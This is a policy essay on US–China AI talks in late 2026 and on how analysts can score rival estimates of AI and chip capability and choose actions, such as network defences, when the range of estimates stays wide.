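The United States and China have not agreed to anything like this. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Their teams had already discussed AI during trade talks earlier that month, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). In the government summaries quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House said the next exchange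 would take place "by November 2026", and China's State Council said "in November 2026".

On 11 November the Russian state outlet Sputnik quoted the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". If this exchange led both sides to use the same tests, it would remove one reason their estimates of a model's ability differ. Incident reports could also supply lower bounds on ability, because they can show what a system has already done, such as breaking into a network.

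The agreement had produced little by late November. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the two sides had not yet settled the details of the incident channel, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

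Bessent said after the talks that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that no written statement from the talks included this. Even a written promise would be hard to check, because outsiders can observe military use less than any other part of an AI programme.

Both governments may also lack the information they are meant to share through the incident channel. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* reports that no US federal law requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The US CAISI has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's AISI. The Chinese government has more power over its companies, but it divides oversight among several agencies, and many of the best technical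 experts work at institutes that can't demand access to the models. Either government could therefore make an honest declaration that is wrong, if its own laboratories hadn't told it everything.

### How to keep score

Bessent also said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chip technology, as AsiaOne reported. That claim is too vague to check because he didn't specify the chips, the measure or the number of years. A checkable version might be: "By 31 December 2028, no company will have shipped 10,000 chips made entirely in China that match Nvidia's H200 in rated speed and memory."

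To score the parties, an analyst should record each estimate when it appears, with its date, the exact quantity and period it covers, and the evidence that would settle it. Jeffrey Kessler's upper estimate of 200,000 Huawei chips for 2025 has a date and a number, but it's hard to score because it's unclear whether he meant to include chips with foreign dies. The analyst should record both readings immediately, before later evidence gives them a reason to prefer one.

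Ruggles and Brodie could check the wartime estimates because the agencies had put monthly figures in a dated document and the Germans had kept records. Radford and colleagues' multipliers for Russian and Ukrainian claims do not measure accuracy in the same way, because nobody knew the true losses.

An analyst can score a party's 90 per cent range by adding the width of the range to 20 times the distance by which it misses the true value. Lower scores are better.

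| Party's 90% range | Width | Penalty for missing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200–800 | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| 400–620 | 220 | 0 | 220 |
| 450–490 | 40 | 20 × 10 | 240 |
| 600–640 | 40 | 20 × 100 | 2,040 |

This rule gives a party a reason to report its real uncertainty. Raising the upper end of the range by one unit adds one point but saves 20 if the truth lies beyond that end, so it is worth doing until the party thinks there is only a 5 per cent chance that the truth is higher. The same applies to the lower end, so the party does best to report a range that it thinks has a 90 per cent chance of containing the truth. A party that gains more from persuading Congress than from a good score may still exaggerate, but readers will be able to see its record.

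A short record is weak evidence of how well calibrated a party is. If only seven of a party's ten 90 per cent ranges contain the truth, it looks overconfident, but a perfectly calibrated party would do that badly or worse about 7 per cent of the time by chance. Several forecasts about the same chip factory are also weaker evidence than the same number of forecasts about unrelated things. The analyst should score each quantity separately, because a party's bias can differ from one to another.

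### Choosing an action when the range stays wide

Governments and companies often have to act before anyone can score the estimates. Suppose a government knows only that a rival's AI programme has between 200 and 800 units, and must decide how well to defend its own computer networks. Basic defences cost $2 billion and full defences cost $12 billion. Attacks will also cause damage, which rises with the size of the rival's programme and is much greater with basic defences. The table gives the total cost in billions of dollars.

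| | Truth is 200 | Truth is 500 | Truth is 800 | Highest cost | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic defences | 2 | 11 | 20 | 20 | 6 |
| Full defences | 12 | 13 | 14 | 14 | 10 |

An action's regret is how much more it costs than the best action for the same true value. If the true value is 200, full defences cost $10 billion more than the government needed to spend. If it is 800, basic defences cost $6 billion more than full ones would have.

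A government that plans for the worst case compares the highest costs and chooses full defences. One that plans for the midpoint looks only at the column for 500 and chooses basic defences. Minimax regret, the rule of choosing the action whose largest possible regret is smallest, also leads to basic defences, because their largest regret is 6 rather than 10.

Planning for the worst case gives no weight to the $10 billion the government would waste if the rival turned out to be weak, and planning for the midpoint ignores both ends of the range. If damage with basic defences rose so fast that their total cost was already $17 billion at 500 units, the midpoint would favour full defences, but the regrets of $6 billion and $10 billion wouldn't change.

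Minimax regret ignores probabilities. If 200 and 800 were the only possible values, a government that put the chance of 800 above 62.5 per cent would have a lower average cost with full defences. Oddly, adding a third option that the government would never choose can also change which of the first two it should prefer under this rule, because regret depends on the best option available.

None of these rules stops a party from influencing the decision by exaggerating, even when the decision-maker assumes only that the truth is somewhere in the range. If the party with the high estimate had claimed 1,000 units instead of 800, and damage kept rising at the same rate, the largest regret for basic defences would be $11.3 billion. Minimax regret and the new midpoint of 600 would then both favour full defences.

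### When one kind of error costs more

Two people can accept the same range and rightly prepare for different numbers. Suppose someone has to choose a number of units to prepare for. Each unit of preparation they turn out not to need costs *o*, and each unit they lack costs *u*. If they prepare for *x*, their regret is *o*(*x* − 200) if the truth is 200 and *u*(800 − *x*) if it is 800. The largest regret is smallest when these are equal, which gives

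*x* = (200*o* + 800*u*) / (*o* + *u*)

If preparing too little would cost a power company three times as much as preparing too much, it should prepare for 650 units. A small firm for which preparing too much would cost three times as much as preparing too little should prepare for 350. The midpoint of 500 is right only when the two errors cost the same.

The same reasoning applies to sabotage, where the stakes are much higher. If a state thinks that missing a real bid for superintelligence would be nine times as bad as attacking a harmless project, it minimises its expected loss by attacking whenever it puts the chance of a real bid above 10 per cent. If it thinks the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent. AI Frontiers warns of a spiral in which each side expects the other to attack on weak evidence and therefore considers attacking first. The size of that danger depends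 on how bad leaders think a mistaken attack would be, and one that led to war between nuclear powers would be disastrous.

### How planning for the high end can feed an arms race

Planning for the high end can also make a high estimate come true. Suppose two countries each have 100 units, and each estimates that the other has between 50 and 150. Each wants only to keep up, but to be safe it builds up to 150. If the high end of the next estimate is again 50 per cent above the true figure, each builds up to 225. After five such rounds, each has about 760 units.

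Each round multiplies both forces by *re*, where *e* is the high estimate divided by the true strength and *r* is the share of that estimate each country tries to match. Here *e* is 1.5 and *r* is 1, so the forces grow by half each round. If each country were content with 60 per cent of the other's highest estimated strength, *re* would be 0.9 and they would have no reason to expand. Two countries with accurate estimates would also stay at 100 if each tried only to match the other.

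The build-up makes the original mistake hard to see, because an analyst who said "150" when the rival had 100 will soon be able to point to a rival with 150. During the missile gap, the Air Force's high estimates supported a case for building more American missiles. Planning for the low end also has risks, as Wohlstetter's later cases showed, since a country that falls far behind may invite the attack it hoped to avoid.

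The government choosing its network defences can also delay part of the decision and pay for better evidence. If 200 and 800 are equally likely, basic defences cost $11 billion on average and full defences cost $13 billion. A government that knew which was correct before choosing would spend either $2 billion or $14 billion, an average of $8 billion. That is $3 billion less than the average for basic defences, so the government should be willing to pay up to $3 billion to find out in time.

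The decision rule also shows which evidence to look for. Under minimax regret, the government would still choose basic defences if the upper end of the range fell from 800 to 600, but it would switch to full defences if the lower end rose from 200 to anything above 350. This government should therefore spend first on looking for data centres missing from the low estimate, and only then on trying to prove that the high estimate is exaggerated.
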